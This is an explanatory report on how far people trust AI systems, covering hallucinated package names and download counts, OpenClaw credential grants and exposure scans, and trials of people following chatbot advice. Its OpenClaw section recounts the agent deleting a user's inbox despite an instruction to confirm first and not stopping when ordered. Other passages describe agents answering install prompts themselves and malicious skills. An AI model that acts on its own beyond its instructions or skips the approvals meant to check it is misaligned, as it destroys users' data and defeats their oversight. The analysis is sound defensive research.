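Companies may fall above or below this range. They can require an approval for every change, while few public projects even have a written AI policy. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found such policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, and only 74% of those policies required human involvement. Companies also have paid reviewers and more to lose from a faulty release.

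But some companies also have far more agent code to read. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* cites Google's report that agents generate 75% of its new code. Anthropic reports merging over 30,000 changes a day, and Manji notes that Anthropic's engineers review what a change is meant to do instead of reading every line. Since September 2026, GitHub's Copilot reviewer has been able to submit approvals that count towards the required number, which is another way to meet an approval rule without a human reader.

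Bashi AI is the only company here with a figure that can be compared with the range. If its engineers read everything they approved, between zero and 27% of its merges went unread, depending on how many of the 71 changes Manji had read.

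## Installing software packages that models invented

The code an agent writes usually depends on packages, which are ready-made software that other people have published. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and security researchers have published harmless packages under two of these invented names. One got over 30,000 downloads in three months, and the other got about two a day. The downloads suggest that people or automated programs acted on both invented names, but the counts don't show how many people did.

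### Why an invented name can work as a tracer

A package registry is a public store of packages. Python developers mostly use PyPI, and JavaScript developers use npm. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that anyone with an email address can publish a package and that neither registry reviews first uploads. Running `pip install` followed by a name fetches whatever package has that name on PyPI. The command fails if nobody has registered the name, but if a stranger has, it succeeds and the stranger's code can run on the user's computer.

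Nobody should have had a reason to install a package with an invented name before a model suggested it, so in principle each later installation can be traced back to the suggestion.

Models build invented package names from familiar parts, so people can arrive at the same names without a model. Churilov found 104 names that all five tested models had invented, and 54 of them were one character away from a real package's name. An invented name may also belong to a real package in another programming language. Vaughan (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, cites research in which 8.7% of invented Python names belonged to real JavaScript packages.

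### Two field tests

Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, noticed that models kept telling people to install a Python package called `huggingface-cli`. The AI company Hugging Face made a real command with that name, but it came in a package called `huggingface_hub`. In December 2023, Lanyado registered an empty package under the invented name. It received more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads in three months, according to his *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. The Register's report, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Hallucinated a Dependency*, gave a figure of more than 15,000 for the same period.

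The downloads may not have come from people following a model's advice. Someone who knew the `huggingface-cli` command could easily have guessed that the package had the same name. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* describes it as unclear whether the downloads resulted from generated code, bad advice on forums or user error. Alibaba had also put the install command in the instructions for one of its research projects, and Hugging Face itself used the package in a project until Lanyado told the company. A developer who followed Alibaba's instructions was trusting Alibaba, even if the name first came from a model.

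*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, by Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido, describes an invented package name that spread through skills, which are text files with instructions for coding agents on particular kinds of tasks. In October 2025, somebody added 47 model-written skills to a public repository, apparently without anyone reviewing them. At least two included instructions to run `react-codeshift`, which seems to be a blend of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. When Eriksen registered the name on January 14, 2026, it appeared in 237 repositories, all of which traced back to the same source. About 100 were direct copies of that source, and one user had copied the file into more than 30 repositories, so the number of people who had chosen to use it was well below 237.

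The package had about 74 downloads on the day Eriksen registered it, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five days. According to him, a new package that nobody wants gets 60 to 100 downloads from automated systems on its first day and none afterwards. He concludes that agents following the skills caused the later downloads. That is plausible, but npm's count doesn't identify who made them. A developer might have copied the command from a skill file, or another researcher might have downloaded the new package out of curiosity. A few such people would account for a large share of the 12 later downloads.

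### How often models invent names

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) conducted the standard study of invented package names, *We Have a Package for You!*, and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples and collected 2.23 million package names, of which 19.7% did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. When they repeated 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% gave the same name in all ten repeats and 39% never gave it again. The repeated names matter most because many users may receive the same one.

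In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models. About half of the 39,969 prompts came from questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a model had written the rest from descriptions of popular packages. Each model answered each prompt once, for a total of 199,840 stored answers. Churilov first published the results in May. In November he checked every name again against the live registries, which lowered the rates by about a fifth, mainly because some supposed inventions were correct import names of real packages. The revised rates are:

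| Model | Python names invented | JavaScript names invented | Both languages | Answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per package name but the lowest per answer, largely because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. All five models invented more names in Python than in JavaScript. Spracklen and colleagues had found a lower rate in Python (15.8%) than in JavaScript (21.3%).

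All five models invented the same 104 package names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These are under 5% of the distinct names the models invented, but they account for about 42% of the times a model named a nonexistent package. Registries could therefore prevent much of the problem by blocking a short list of names. PyPI's rules already block some of them.

Churilov concludes that the newer models are at the level of the commercial models of 2024, the best of which invented 3.59% of its package names. The two studies collected names differently, however, so the comparison is only a loose one. Spracklen and colleagues took some names from install commands and also asked the model twice per sample to list the packages needed, which gave them about 3.9 names per sample. Churilov took names only from the install commands and import statements in the answers, and collected about 0.7 per sample.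 A model asked for a list may well name more obscure packages, so the newer models could have improved less than they appear to have.

Differences in method can change the measured rate severalfold. Lanyado reported 24.2% for GPT-4, about six times the 4.05% that Spracklen and colleagues measured, probably in part because he counted questions instead of package names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. Counting Python's built-in modules as invented packages would have raised this to 32.3%.

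The invention rate also depends on the prompts. In Churilov's test, it ranged from 2.28% on the older Stack Overflow questions to 5.44% on model-written prompts about recently popular packages. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) found a rate near zero on realistic Python tasks. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested a small model that developers can run on their own machines. Even after a retry, the model named suspect packages for up to 10% of routine requests and 40% to 73% of requests designed to elicit them. About half of the suspect names already existed on PyPI, so a researcher could no longer use them as tracers.

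An invented name can do harm only if someone has registered it. Of the 2,282 distinct names in Churilov's test, 25 (1.1%) were registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Security researchers may have registered some of the others. According to OpenSourceMalware, researchers seeking bug bounties were responsible for between 25% and 41% of the malicious packages added to a public database in late 2024 and early 2025. Churilov also found at least 23 suggested names that had been used for malware before the registries removed it.

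As a rough estimate from these figures, about 2,700 of every 100,000 answers would contain an invented name. If models suggest the registered names as often as the other invented names, about 30 of those 2,700 answers would contain a name that somebody registers within six months. Most of those 30 answers would probably lead to harmless packages.

Churilov had accidentally left his list of shared names public for those six months, so he could check whether publishing names leads people to register them. Somebody registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each group. The comparison was too small to reliably detect an increase unless the rate rose to about 10%.

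### What a download count includes

npm counts a download whenever its servers successfully send a package file. As npm's *numeric precision matters* explains, this includes files sent to build servers, mirrors (copies of the registry) and robots that analyse every package. The count also misses many installations, because a computer that has installed a package before usually reuses its saved copy. npm once estimated that about 66% of installations needed no download for this reason.

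| Source of downloads | Typical effect on the count | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| People | Once per computer and version | Ordinary installer, but agents and builds use it too |
| Agents | As for people, or more if each session starts on a clean system | Usually looks the same as a person |
| Automated builds | Possibly once for every build | Sometimes a label set by the build system |
| Mirrors | Once per version, usually on the first day | Often their own software, such as bandersnatch |
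| Security scanners | A burst after each new version | Timing, and sometimes unusual software |

PyPI keeps a public log of which program made each download (*Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, Python Packaging User Guide). Loïc Estève used such data in *PyPI in the face* to examine a new package called skore. In March 2025, the two common installers, pip and uv, made only 642 of its 2,214 downloads (29%), but by June their share had risen to 72%. Counts for little-used packages are therefore the easiest to misread, and mirrors are likely to inflate them, according to PyPI Stats. Lanyado did not publish a breakdown by installer for `huggingface-cli`, but a researcher could probably still make one from the log.

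A breakdown would remove most mirrors but not automated builds, because a build server uses pip just as a person does. Estève's project, the machine-learning package scikit-learn, gets about 100 million downloads a month, while its website has 1.2 million visitors. Some downloads also fail to install. EuroSciPy's summary of his talk mentions a package downloaded 50,000 times a day even though it produced an error on installation.

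Lanyado's 30,000 downloads come to about 330 a day. A single build job that installed the package on a clean system every five minutes would produce 288 a day, so the count could reflect thousands of people or a few neglected servers. Automation can cause large jumps in downloads. Amplifying's *npm downloads* shows installations of OpenAI's Codex rising from about 1 million a day to between 13 and 46 million a day for one week in May 2026, before returning to their earlier level.

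*pre-PEP*, a proposal to standardise what installers report about themselves, points out that PyPI's statistics depend on these reports, which makes agents hard to separate from people. In *Data deep dive #1*, Probabl investigated whether coding agents were behind scikit-learn's growth, but it could not find continuous data on agent use and had to rely on a substitute measure. Registries could count agents' downloads separately if package installers reported which agent was running them, as the research platform Prolific's command-line program does. Its *agentenv* component (2026) detects the agent and passes the agent's name to Prolific's servers.

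### What a control package can show

Lanyado registered an empty package called `blabladsa123` as a control, to find out how many downloads came from scanners that fetch every new package. Its downloads give a baseline because models and people were unlikely to come up with that name. He did not publish the package's download count or explain how he adjusted for it.

A nonsense name cannot account for people who guess. That takes another control with a plausible name, such as one resembling a real command, that models do not suggest. The calculation is then:

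**downloads due to the suggestion ≈ downloads of the suggested name − downloads of an equally plausible name that models don't suggest**

Suppose the suggested name gets 30,000 downloads, the plausible control 9,000 and the nonsense control 1,000. Mirrors and scanners would account for about 1,000 of the 30,000, and guesses and similar mistakes for another 8,000. The remaining 21,000 would be due to the suggestion, including any downloads that came indirectly, through documentation or automated builds.

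The researcher would have to register all the packages on the same day and publish the same number of versions of each, since every new version brings another 60 to 100 automated downloads. The researcher would also need more than one plausible control, because download counts for such names vary enormously. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen registered 128 names that appeared in documentation and scripts but belonged to no package. They received 121,539 downloads in seven months, and three of them accounted for 79%. Eriksen did not select the names on the basis of model suggestions, so ordinary mistakes in documentation can produce counts as large as Lanyado's without a model being involved.

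Even a perfect control would not count the people who saw the suggestion and ignored it. If models had recommended `huggingface-cli` 100,000 times in those three months and every download followed from a recommendation, 30,000 downloads would mean users acted on 30% of the recommendations. With ten million recommendations, the share would be 0.3%. The companies that run the models could count the recommendations by searching their records for the name.

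### Why the two counts differ so much

`huggingface-cli` averaged about 140 times as many downloads a day as `react-codeshift` after the latter's first day. The difference makes sense because far more people had a reason to want the Hugging Face tool. Several widely used models recommended the package, the command of the same name was already familiar, and two large companies had referred to the package in their own projects. `react-codeshift` was supposed to help update older code for React, a JavaScript library. An agent would run it only if a developer had one of the copied skills and asked for that kind of update. Eriksen found no popular repositories among the 237.

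In Eriksen's larger study, too, the number of places mentioning a name was a poor guide to how often it was installed. The name with the most downloads (48,356) appeared in 23 npm packages, while another, in 126 packages, had only 93. The 114 names for which he gives no separate count averaged about 117 downloads each, little more than scanners alone produce, although he had registered most of them only recently.

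Even a few downloads a day can matter, because an attacker might need only one computer with valuable passwords on it. At 2.4 a day, `react-codeshift` would reach almost 900 downloads in a year. That rate is also higher than most packages had in about 2017, when 87% of those in the npm registry had no more than one download a day, according to npm's *download counts*.

### When the agent installs the package

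A person who copies an install command from a chatbot decides to install that package, however carelessly, but a coding agent may install one without any person deciding to. The command in the `react-codeshift` skills used npx, a tool that fetches and runs npm packages. It shows the prompt "Ok to proceed?" before installing anything new, but Eriksen says that agents answer yes themselves, so a person may not see the prompt.

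The agent's software may ask the user before running an install command, unless a standing permission already covers it, such as an allow-rule for npm. Vaughan notes that in permissive modes, Codex can install an npm package without prompting. The model can therefore invent a package name while writing code and install the package in the next command. The user approved such commands earlier, perhaps for a different task, and without this package in mind. The human pass-through rate is then 100%, even for a user who would have spotted the false name immediately.

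Agents can also avoid the mistake in ways a chatbot can't. They can look up a package before using it, which Churilov says could eliminate invented names, though he did not test agents. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails and the agent can look for the right package. But once an attacker has registered it, the installation produces no such error, and an agent that only checks whether the package exists would accept the attacker's version.

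Download counts also become a poor measure of people's decisions when agents install the packages. Ten downloads could come from ten people who each decided to copy a chatbot's command, or from one developer whose agent followed a faulty skill on ten clean systems. That developer may have made only one decision, which was to let the agent install packages. An unreviewed change can also add an invented name to a project's list of required packages, and every automated build then downloads that package again.

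When users let an agent install packages without asking, one permission can lead to many downloads. The download count then reflects what the agent is allowed to do more than how many people trusted the suggestion. Estimating the role of people's trust would require knowing how many users give this permission and how many installations each of them allows through it. Registries record neither number, but the companies that make the agents could collect both.

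## Handing over credentials and standing access: OpenClaw

Permission to install packages lets an agent act on one computer. A personal agent also needs access to its user's accounts, which it gets through passwords, keys and tokens that usually keep working until someone cancels them. OpenClaw, a personal agent, spread rapidly in early 2026. Internet scans found tens of thousands of OpenClaw installations that strangers could reach, and one widely repeated figure is half a million. These counts measure how many people set the software up carelessly, but not how much access they chose to give it.

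### What people connect

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer or a rented server and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot and renamed it twice in late January 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) report in *ASTELD* that 60,000 people starred (bookmarked) the project on GitHub within four days of the second renaming.

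OpenClaw can do little more than a chatbot when only a language model is attached. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a post for the security company Bitsight, Cruz writes that users can add Gmail, a web browser, chat services such as Slack and Microsoft Teams, work tools such as GitHub and Notion, social media accounts and smart home devices. The agent can also read and change files on the machine it runs on.

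Some users go on to give OpenClaw access to their money. Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* counted more than 127 add-on skills that request private keys or passwords, including secret keys for the payment service Stripe and master passwords for password managers. A master password opens every account stored in the manager, so a user who hands it over may grant access to dozens of accounts without considering each one.

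These lists show what people can connect, but finding out what a typical user does connect would require a survey or records from the services.

### Tokens, scopes and lifetimes

Suppose a user wants an agent to sort their Gmail. Typically, the software sends the user to a Google page that lists the requested permissions. If the user agrees, Google issues an access token, a long string of characters that the software attaches to each later request, so the agent never receives the password.

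Each token has a scope, the set of actions it allows. Gmail has separate scopes for reading mail, for sending it, and for full access, which includes permanent deletion. If an agent with a read-only token tries to delete a message, Google rejects the request.

Google's access tokens expire after about an hour, but the software can also get a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user again. A refresh token can last for months or until the user revokes it. Other services issue API keys, which are passwords for programs. Many have no expiry date, and some allow everything the account's owner can do.

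A token keeps working after the task is done because the service has no record of the task. Google can check that a token allows reading mail, but not that the user only wanted today's newsletters sorted. OpenClaw is also meant to work while its user is away. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes how its central program, the gateway, keeps connections to chat services and model providers open. One user found that the agent was waking 48 times a day just to check whether anything was scheduled.

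People may also forget that an agent has access. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks, quoted in Claw Times, says companies try out agents, lose interest and leave them running with their credentials intact.

### When users decide

By the rough estimate given earlier, Claude Code asks for credentials or access about once every 70 sessions, and it asks when a job needs them. OpenClaw users seem to make many of their decisions about credentials and access before the agent has done any work.

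The evidence comes from *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, September 2026). They collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from January 31 to April 26, 2026 that mentioned OpenClaw by any of its names. A language model picked out first-person accounts of using it. GPT-5 mini then labelled each account with the value at stake (such as privacy or affordability), the part of the agent involved, whether the value was met, and what happened as a result. This left 73,093 posts for analysis.

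About one post in ten was mainly about what the agent could access and who controlled that access. Of these, 2,425 described an outcome, most often a risk to the user's data or systems (719 posts). The researchers read a random sample of 20 of the 719 and concluded that users were describing access they had granted when they installed the agent, rather than damage they had suffered. One person was "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools".

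Twenty posts is a small sample for such a conclusion. Even if all 20 fitted the description, about 100 of the 719 could still have described actual damage. The model used one label for both actual and expected harm, so the large sample can't show how common each was.

Some users kept giving the agent more access after they installed it. Ma and colleagues found them among posts about what the agent could do by itself. One was arranging a phone number for the agent and "access to a debit card". The researchers describe these enthusiasts as widening the agent's reach rather than taking it back, whereas the cautious users in the other sample set limits at the start. If this widening is typical, users give agents more access over time.

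Installation is also a poor time to decide, because the user has not yet seen how the agent behaves. OpenClaw's set-up shows an explicit warning, but Cruz thinks most users click through without fully understanding what they are configuring. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, argue that a warning is not enough for people without technical training, who may not understand the risk, know which setting would reduce it, or be able to change that setting.

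Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026, *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*) searched more than 25,000 posts from OpenClaw-related forums and found only 162 that described a concrete security concern.

### The inbox incident

In late February 2026, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was trying out OpenClaw when it began deleting the messages in her inbox. She had told it to confirm before acting. According to her account, which Krebs on Security (2026) quotes, she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini hosting it. Her screenshots show her ordering it to stop. Krebs on Security does not report what caused the deletions or whether she recovered the messages.

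"Confirm before acting" was a text instruction that the model read along with everything else in the conversation, so its effect depended on the model. A model can misread an instruction or give it too little weight, and the software may drop it when shortening a long conversation. Yue's order to stop was also an instruction and could fail in the same ways.

An enforced limit works outside the model. For example, the agent's software could hold every deletion until the user pressed a button, or the mail service could refuse deletions that the agent's token didn't allow. If Yue's agent was using a token, she might have been able to stop it from her phone by revoking the token in her mail account's settings.

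Users can easily mistake an instruction to the agent for a limit enforced by software. Ma and colleagues quote someone who described OpenClaw's configuration as "a set of instructions your agent follows with full permissions". Another user had a rule that "nothing sends without a human". That rule is dependable only if software enforces it, and users can't tell from the wording whether it does.

Limits in the agent's own software can also fail. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, which the project has since repaired. One recurring fault was that permissions did not carry over correctly between steps of a request. The audit also showed that revoking access has to affect tasks already running. A token's scope is more dependable because the mail service enforces it even if the agent's software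 is faulty or controlled by an attacker.

But scopes are coarse, so a token that lets an agent delete newsletters also lets it delete contracts. Telling the two apart requires a rule in the agent's software or a person who checks each deletion, and people are not very reliable at this. In Yan's experiment, participants who had to approve each action individually still allowed 40% of the oversteps.

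### Tracing the scan figures

Li and colleagues cite three separate counts of OpenClaw installations by different companies: about 500,000 that were exposed, 30,000 with "material security risks" and 15,000 that attackers could exploit. Because the counts are separate, dividing one by another doesn't give the share of exposed installations at risk.

The 500,000 figure comes from an interview Maor gave VentureBeat on March 24, 2026, which nextcoreenews' *500K OpenClaw Instances Expose Enterprise AI Without Kill Switch* (2026) reposted. During the interview, Maor looked up the number of instances in the database of Censys, a company that scans the internet, and found "almost half a million". He had seen 230,000 the week before. The article does not give his search terms.

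A week later, CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) searched the same database and found 63,070 installations. The published search covered four ports (numbered entry points on a computer) and only installations that had responded to a very recent scan. A fall of 87% in seven days is hard to believe, even if some owners took theirs offline. Maor's search was probably broader, and may have included old records or pages that merely mentioned OpenClaw. In October, Censys counted over 54,000 exposed control panels, according to ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI* (2026). The half-million figure is probably several times too high.

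The 30,000 figure comes from Cruz. Bitsight scanned the internet daily from January 27 to February 8 and counted every distinct installation it saw on OpenClaw's usual port, including any that were online for only a day. It did not sort them by risk, but VentureBeat's table called them all "exposed instances with security risks", and Li and colleagues later cited the figure and called the risks "material".

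The third figure, 15,200 in VentureBeat's table, is another security company's count of installations with known flaws that let an attacker run commands. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the company, SecurityScorecard, found 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses, so even a careful count of installations doesn't show the number of machines or owners.

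The earliest of these counts that Censys published itself, in Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, was 21,639.

| Date in 2026 | What the count covers | Number | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | Control panels, found by page title | 21,639 | Censys |
| January 27 to February 8 | All installations seen on the usual port over 13 days | over 30,000 | Cruz |
| February | SecurityScorecard's count, still rising | 40,214 | Infosecurity Magazine |
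| February | SecurityScorecard's later peak | 135,000 | CyberDesserts |
| March 24 | Maor's look-up, search terms not given | almost 500,000 | nextcoreenews |
| March 31 | Installations that had just responded on four ports | 63,070 | CyberDesserts |
| October | Control panels | over 54,000 | ClawBeat |

A scan counts the addresses that respond in a way typical of OpenClaw. It misses installations that accept connections only from their own computer or through a protected tunnel, which is how Censys says the software's makers intended it to be set up. It also can't normally get past the login page, and most of the control panels Censys found in January still required a token. An empty trial installation on a rented server therefore counts the same as one connected to a company's mail and bank account.

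### Access given and access exposed

Most people who exposed an installation probably just wanted to reach their agent from elsewhere. Cruz describes two ways this weakens security. During set-up, the user chooses whether OpenClaw accepts connections only from the same computer, from any network, or through a private network. Someone who picks "any network" and then tries to connect is stopped by a check, and the error message names a setting that relaxes it. Others put a second program in front of OpenClaw to pass on outside connections. OpenClaw then treats every visitor as local, which can leave the control panel open without a password. Where OpenClaw did require a password, it accepted the single letter "a".

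Sources disagree about how much of this exposure users chose. Censys says OpenClaw accepts only local connections by default, while a Reddit user quoted by Ma and colleagues says it shipped open to everyone. The default may have differed between versions. If it was open, some owners exposed their agents without deciding to.

The damage a stranger can do depends largely on what the owner has deliberately connected. MITRE (2026) reports that in January a researcher found hundreds of exposed control panels and could read credentials for the connected applications from OpenClaw's configuration file. The researcher could also give the agent orders through its chat window. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026) reports that OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, moved secrets to a protected store but did not encrypt them there.

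Attackers can also gain access to an agent that doesn't appear in any scan. In February, someone on a criminal forum offered access to a British chief executive's computer for $25,000. The main selling point was the executive's OpenClaw installation, which the seller said came with every conversation the executive had had with the agent, the company's production database and the keys to a trading account. The seller had an interest in exaggerating, but if the listing was accurate, an intruder could get all of this from one place because the executive had trusted an assistant with it.

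Skills can also pass on access. Li and colleagues cite an audit by Koi Security that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 in OpenClaw's public marketplace. A user who thought carefully about trusting the agent may install one of these skills without considering whether to trust its author.

An estimate of how much people trust their agents should therefore count the access people meant to give them, whether or not a stranger could reach it. A separate estimate of how often attackers get to use that access should account for exposure.

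### How to measure standing access

Four quantities would describe what a user has handed over:

- the number of accounts connected
- the scope of each grant, counted as the kinds of action it permits (such as reading, sending, deleting and paying)
- the lifetime of each grant, from the day the user gives it to the day it expires or the user revokes it
- the share of the granted access that the agent ever uses

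One way to combine them is to count permission-days. A token that allows three kinds of action and stays valid for 90 days provides 270 permission-days. If the agent reads mail on 80 of those days, sends some on 40 and deletes some on 2, it uses 122 of them. Then

**share used = permission-days used ÷ permission-days granted**

In a hypothetical example, the two partners of a design studio connect an agent to six accounts and review the connections after 90 days. They gave it the payment key to trace one missing payment. They connected the website 30 days before the review, for a redesign that took two days.

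| Account (all figures invented) | Permissions | Days valid | Permission-days granted | Permission-days used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Read, send, delete | 90 | 270 | 122 |
| Shared files | Read, share, delete | 90 | 270 | 35 |
| Team chat | Read, send | 90 | 180 | 170 |
| Invoicing | Read, send, delete | 90 | 270 | 9 |
| Payment service | Read, pay | 90 | 180 | 1 |
| Website | Read, publish, delete | 30 | 90 | 5 |
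| Total | 16 permissions | | 1,260 | 342 |

The agent used 13 of its 16 permissions at least once but only 27% of the permission-days, so the first figure makes the grants look better chosen than they were. It never deleted a shared file, deleted an invoice or made a payment, and leaving out those three permissions would have removed 270 permission-days. Cancelling the payment key and the website login as soon as their jobs were done would have removed 262, some of which overlap with the 270. Neither step would have prevented anything the agent did.

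Some unused access is unavoidable, since an agent that sends invoices three times a quarter needs a valid token on each of those days. The total also counts reading a calendar the same as paying a bill, so it is best to report it separately for each kind of action. In the studio, the agent could make payments for 90 days but made none.

Unused permissions matter because they determine how much harm an unwanted action can do. Suppose the studio's agent takes 100 actions a day, or 9,000 in the period, and one in 1,000 is unwanted. That makes nine unwanted actions, and if nobody approves each action and nothing else blocks them, all those within the agent's permissions take effect. Removing the permission to pay might not reduce that number, but it would ensure that none of them was a payment.

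Neither the scans nor the study by Ma and colleagues provides real values for this table. The scans can't detect connected accounts, and the study gives no figures for accounts, scopes, lifetimes or how much of their access agents used. Companies such as Google and Slack could supply much of this data, because they issue the tokens and can record each one's scope, issue date and use. Volunteers could also run a local program that lists what their agent can access and compares that list with the agent's logs.

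Such records would cover only the access users have already given. To find out what users would grant if a model asked, researchers could have an assistant request more access than it needs. For example, an assistant that only needs to read mail could also ask for permission to delete it. The researchers would record how many people agreed and how many of those later revoked the permission.

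## Acting on a chatbot's personal advice

Unlike an agent with a user's passwords, a chatbot that only gives advice has no effect until the user acts on it. In a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, 75.6% of people who discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o later reported following its advice. In a study of real conversations with Claude, 0.018% contained signs that a user had acted on the model's words against their own values. The figures are compatible because the trial counted people who followed any advice, nearly all of it harmless, while the second study looked for regrettable outcomes in conversations of every kind.

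### The AI Security Institute's trial

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered 16 questions about it, such as whether they often had difficulty sleeping. They then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, knowing that it was an AI model and that they should treat its advice with caution. Two to three weeks later, 2,190 of them reported whether they had followed the advice.

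The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups. Eight groups discussed a personal problem with versions of GPT-4o whose instructions differed in whether they stressed safety, whether they asked for specific, practical steps, and whether they included the participant's personal details. The ninth, a control group, talked to GPT-4o about hobbies or interests.

In the eight advice groups, 75.6% of participants reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group. Giving the model personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. The instructions about safety and practical steps made no reliable difference.

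The effect of personal details is small, and another trial suggests the opposite. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship topics with a model on five consecutive days. After the first day, people with a personalised model reported taking up less of its advice than people with an ordinary one. Some of the personalised models were meant to draw on earlier conversations, but there were none yet, so the extra instructions in their prompts may have caused the difference. Reported uptake rose in every group over the five days, which fits Luettgau and colleagues' finding that experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow advice.

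Luettgau and colleagues also examined whether people were more cautious when more was at stake. GPT-4o graded the most important piece of advice in each conversation by how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming it was. Over 60% of participants reported following the advice even when the stakes were high, and the researchers found no reliable link between the stakes and whether people followed the advice. They conclude that users don't adjust their reliance to the possible consequences.

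That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The estimate suggested that people followed advice less often when the stakes were higher, and its uncertainty range only just included zero, so a modest drop is quite possible. The grade also describes the most important advice in a conversation, which may not be the advice the person followed. Someone advised to change careers and update their CV might have only updated their CV, yet would count as having followed high-stakes advice. The results for severity have the same weakness. Participants with the most severe problems had the lowest rate of following advice, but it was still 62%.

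Personal advice did not improve well-being more than a chat about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had chatted about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Personalised advice led to slightly higher well-being than advice without personal details, but not higher than the hobby chat. In every group, symptoms of depression or anxiety worsened meaningfully for about 6% to 8% of participants.

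### What the 75.6% measures

Like the approval rate for permission prompts, the 75.6% doesn't measure how often people accept something bad. The trial was designed to contain almost no bad advice. A second model checked every message from GPT-4o, and the software replaced any that looked harmful. When the researchers reviewed the flagged messages, they judged that 0.09% of all messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. Even if the researchers had let those messages through, a pass-through rate measured on 22 people would have had a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

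Following good advice from a chatbot is sensible. If GPT-4o suggested giving up late coffee to a careful person who sleeps badly, that person would probably do it.

The 75.6% figure also depends on participants' own reports, as Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge. People may misremember what they did or give the answer they think the researchers want. In the control group, 59.5% said they had followed advice from a conversation about hobbies. Subtracting that from 75.6% would not remove the bias, because hobby advice, such as to try a new board game, can be easier and more pleasant to follow than advice about a difficult boss.

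A single yes-or-no answer can also make people look more compliant than they are, because a 20-minute conversation usually contains several suggestions. If someone receives five and has a 25% chance of following each, the chance that they follow at least one is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. So if participants answered yes whenever they had followed any of the advice, they could have ignored three-quarters of the model's suggestions and still produced the trial's result.

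Some participants would have done the same thing without the advice. Someone who has been meaning to see a doctor for months may finally go after GPT-4o recommends it. The trial can't separate such cases from those in which the advice changed what a person did, because it had no group that considered the same problem without a chatbot. Participants were somewhat more likely to follow advice they had found surprising, which suggests that they did more than confirm their existing plans. This is only a correlation, but one would expect the opposite if people followed only advice that matched what they already believed.

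A 20-minute conversation also gives a model time to persuade, so some of the following may not come from default trust at all.

### What people do when researchers can observe them

Three experiments recorded people's behaviour rather than relying only on their accounts of it. They show that advice can change real decisions, but that people's opinions of the adviser poorly predict how much.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven investment products. Participants could earn a bonus that depended on how their choices performed. After their first choice, the researchers randomly showed them one of two portfolios recommended by AI, either aggressive or conservative, and let them revise their own.

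Seeing the aggressive recommendation instead of the conservative one led people to take more risk in their final portfolios. The average difference between the two groups' portfolios was about 37% of the difference between the recommendations. The researchers detected no difference between the groups in return relative to risk.

In the pension experiment, 81% of participants revised their portfolio, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation. By a yes-or-no measure, 77% therefore followed the advice at least to some extent, which is very close to the 75.6% in the UK trial. But those who revised made only about half of the suggested change. A short explanation of the recommendation had no detectable effect, which suggests that participants were not responding mainly to the model's arguments.

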